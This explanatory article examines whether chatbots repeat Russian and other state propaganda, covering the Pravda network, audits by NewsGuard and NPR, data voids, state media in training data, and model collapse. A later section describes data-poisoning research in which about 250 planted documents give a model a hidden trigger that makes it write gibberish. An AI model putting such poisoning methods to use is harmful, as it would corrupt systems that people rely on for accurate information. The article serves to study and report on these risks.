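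The Talarico answers almost certainly came from live retrieval, since no company trains and releases a new model overnight. In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a claim came from retrieval or training. A chatbot that cites a page has retrieved it, but the claim in its answer may still come from somewhere else. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a Washington University in St. Louis study which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.

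### The Pravda network

Most of the worry about deliberate planting concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that pose as news sites for particular countries. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The EU has since sanctioned Tigerweb, the company behind it, and Tigerweb's founder, but DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found the sites still publishing in bulk. In early February 2026, more than twenty of them claimed, without evidence, that Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister that Ukraine had run out of soldiers. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

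The sites mostly copy and translate Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, a NewsGuard report, count nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025, or almost 60 articles per site per day. They describe these articles as repeating 115 false claims, but not all of them can, because that would mean about 55,000 articles per claim, and one claim that NewsGuard traced appeared on only 11 sites. Most of the output is probably ordinary Russian news and propaganda.

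The articles are numerous but have few readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the intended readers are machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* treats as fact that the articles end up in the training data of the major chatbots.

The evidence about motive is mostly circumstantial, because publishing the same story on dozens of sites could also push it up in ordinary search results or make it look widely reported. The evidence is better for a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. Zaikova's *Russia creates network of fake websites to influence AI chatbots* summarises 73 internal documents obtained by Bloomberg, which include a plan to launch imitation encyclopedias, media outlets and think tanks to influence search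 engines and language models.

Writers on other websites also help the Pravda network, often unintentionally, by linking to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to its sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. ISD's *Link by link* points out that search engines count a link as a sign of trust even when the page around it debunks the article. Critics can avoid this by leaving out the link or marking it for search engines to ignore.

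### NewsGuard's test of Claude

In late April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude on 20 false claims from that year, ten from Russian sources and ten from Iranian or pro-Iranian ones. It used three prompts for each claim: an "innocent" prompt that asked neutrally whether the claim was true, a "leading" prompt that assumed it was, and a "malign" prompt that asked for help spreading it. NewsGuard counts the innocent and leading prompts, 20 for each country, as typical use.

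Claude repeated the falsehood in 3 of its 20 answers to typical prompts about pro-Kremlin claims, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. It also did so in answer to 2 of the 10 malign prompts. For the Iranian claims, it failed on 4 of 20 typical prompts and none of the malign ones.

One leading prompt concerned a supposed Human Rights Watch report that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the river Tisza to escape the draft. Claude confirmed the claim and cited a Pravda site and an RT article. The RT article said that 45 men had died there in total. Ukrainian officials put deaths on all the country's borders at 70 in four years.

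Marchl and colleagues call the 15% a sharp increase, because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of its answers to similar prompts in seven earlier audits. But the 15% is three answers out of 20, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. If the rate had stayed at 4%, three or more such answers would still turn up in about one in 23 audits of this size. The result reasonably suggests that something had changed, but NewsGuard would need many more prompts to establish it.

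The 15% figure for Claude comes only from prompts about claims that NewsGuard already knew to be false and in circulation. Few users ask about such claims, so the figure does not describe Claude's answers in general.

### Manipulation or missing pages?

NewsGuard had earlier reported much higher rates. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) describes how NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 57 prompts about stories from John Mark Dougan's fake local newspapers. The chatbots repeated those stories 32% of the time. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers.

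In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected to NewsGuard's March 2025 figure. NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts, some of the prompts were obscure and designed to get around safety filters, and the count mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

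The team then ran its own test on a single day in April 2025. It put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and two-thirds of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the citation to support the falsehood.

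The three prompts about well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked led to no citations of Pravda. All 34 citations of Pravda came from the ten prompts about narrow claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia that hardly anyone but Pravda had written about. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was a data void, a subject on which a search finds few good pages. If the network had successfully groomed the models, its claims should have appeared in answers to broad questions too.

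This is a good argument against the idea that bulk publishing had changed the information the models had absorbed in training by 2025, but it is weaker as reassurance. The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, ten of which were chosen to be obscure or taken from NewsGuard. More importantly, a propagandist who invents a story automatically creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has written about an event that did not happen. The Talarico video exploited such a gap, whether or not its makers had chatbots in mind. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose but doubt that Pravda does, since it copies everything instead of concentrating on neglected subjects.

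The two explanations call for different remedies. Blocking the Pravda sites would help against manipulation, but would leave a chatbot without information about laboratories in Armenia. A fact check provides that information, but doesn't always work. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found several models repeating false claims before and after it published its corrections.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme data void. They asked four models which country a disputed territory belonged to. When a question was in a country's language, the models could retrieve only articles from that country's state media. Answers moved towards that country's claims, and moved most when the articles were written in English for foreigners. Mixing the state media of all the claimants made the answers more consistent between languages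 but no more accurate when judged against Wikipedia. The models were old (the best was GPT-4o), so the effect may differ in size for current ones.

### How chatbots compare with search engines

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with four search engines, to judge the chatbots' failure rate against what people would otherwise have found. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time. For instance, when asked why Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries, which Russia had shelled, all six rejected the claim.

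In comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures, meaning answers that never challenged the claim and searches where every relevant result on the first page repeated it. The chatbots did better by this measure. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Google objected that such queries are rare. They are, but people type them when a rumour is spreading.

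| Test of chatbots | Date | Different prompts | Answers that repeated or failed to debunk the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chatbots, reported by Axios | June 2024 | 57 | 32% |
| Four chatbots, Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 | 5% |
| Claude, pro-Kremlin claims, Marchl and colleagues | April 2026 | 20 typical | 15% |
| Six chatbots, NPR | July 2026 | 30 | About 25% |

The rows can't show a trend because the claims differ and NPR's scoring was the strictest. To pass, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it properly and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a claim that the magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Claude had treated the same claim as true in April.

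### Common misconceptions and new claims

Before chatbots could search the web, researchers worried more about falsehoods that models had learned in training. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. At its best, GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a similar model with 125 million.

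One reason larger models scored lower on truthfulness is that a better predictor of web text also repeats common myths more reliably, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The gap also came partly from the scoring, which counted irrelevant or empty answers as truthful, and small models gave many of those. The team had also dropped some questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowered that model's score, but the same trend appeared in other model families.

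Larger models no longer repeat more misconceptions than smaller ones, mainly because of post-training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions before post-training, and much better after it. A high score today would be weaker evidence that a model avoids misconceptions, because the questions and answers have been on the public web for five years and the model may have memorised them.

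More recent tests suggest that chatbots handle familiar falsehoods well. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracies such as rigged voting machines, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Chatbots are now more vulnerable to claims that are a few hours old and that nobody has yet answered than to claims repeated on thousands of pages.

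### State media in the training data

The best evidence that governments affect models through training is about slant more than false claims. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 189 million Chinese documents from a public training collection. They found that about 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the text.

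The team trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted news to test whether such text changes a model. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, which probably made it easier to influence than a commercial model.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a commercial model, so the team compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Raters who did not know which was which judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. The gap could partly reflect what ordinary Chinese speakers write. But across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended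 to give more favourable answers about governments that control the press more tightly, which fits with state media being responsible.

Independent publishers are making this imbalance worse by blocking web crawlers, a reasonable step to protect their work. Li and colleagues studied state-funded media, including both the BBC and RT, in English web crawls. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last jump came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. Part of the rise reflects a reclassification of Voice of America's parent agency, but with older labels the share still reached 82%. All these outlets together make up only about 0.2% of English pages, but state media account for 17.8% of web text in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

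### How few documents does it take?

The Pravda network is a small part of the English web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 of its English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, while a single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages. DFRLab still expects these pages to skew future models, and cites research on planted documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden flaw. The number hardly depended on the model's size, although the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer.

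But that experiment trained models to write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other document contradicted the 250 planted ones. With a false claim about Ukraine, the training data also includes many other texts about Ukraine, which may contradict it. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that 250 articles, or even 40,000, can make a model repeat a false news story.

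Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied a false claim from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers further trained a Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected ones and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. It often did so without giving the false number, so a check for the figure 183 would have missed those answers.

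The false posts made up 1.76% of the text in that training, hundreds of times the Pravda network's share of a web crawl. They also came at the end of the model's training, when it is probably easier to influence. The experiment shows that a model can learn ordinary falsehoods from its training text, but not how many it would take in a full-sized training mix.

DFRLab's tests leave it uncertain whether false claims placed on the web reach chatbot answers through training data. It gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The article had appeared in Common Crawl at least 17 times. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, which had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl. Most of Pravda's articles are too recent to test on that model. A model that can complete an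 RT article from its opening may still describe the claim as false when a user asks about it.

Developers can also remove such pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions and then filtered the remaining Russian text by topic.

### When models learn from models

Web text can get worse as training data even if nobody plants false claims in it. If models write a growing share of the web and new models learn from it, each generation copies the errors of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers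 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Rare subjects disappear first, and simple chance is enough to explain it. Suppose a training set has 1,000 articles and k of them concern a rare disease. A model learns the right proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new articles, which become the next model's entire training set. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is:

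P(gone) = (1 − k ÷ 1,000)^1,000

With two articles, the chance that the count falls to zero is about 14%. Once it reaches zero it stays there, because no later model is trained on text about the disease. If the count stays above zero, it may have risen or fallen, and it could still reach zero in the next generation.

| Articles at the start | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
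| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 1% | 21% | 42% |
| 10 in 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

A subject with 500 articles would hardly be affected. Real models make this worse when they favour likely tokens, because rare subjects then appear even less often in their output than in their training data.

The example depends on throwing away the human articles each time, and no developer has a reason to do that. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data in every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, had each generation train on the original data plus everything generated since. In a simple statistical model, where E is the error after training on real data alone, they proved:

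error after n generations, old data replaced = n × E

error after n generations, old data kept ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

If generated text replaces the earlier data, the error is ten times as large after ten generations. If the earlier data are kept, the error always stays below twice its original size, because each new batch of generated text is a smaller share of the training set and does less harm. Experiments with small language models were consistent with this. In the example above, keeping the data would mean leaving the original articles about the disease in the training set.

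Real developers are much closer to this case. They still have the crawls from before 2022, and most new web pages are still human-written. The protection weakens if the total amount of text grows but the amount a developer can train on does not, because human text then makes up a shrinking share of each model's training data. Old crawls also contain nothing about a disease discovered next year. If few people write about it and models generate the rest, a later model will depend on a handful of human pages, and so will a chatbot that searches for information about the disease.
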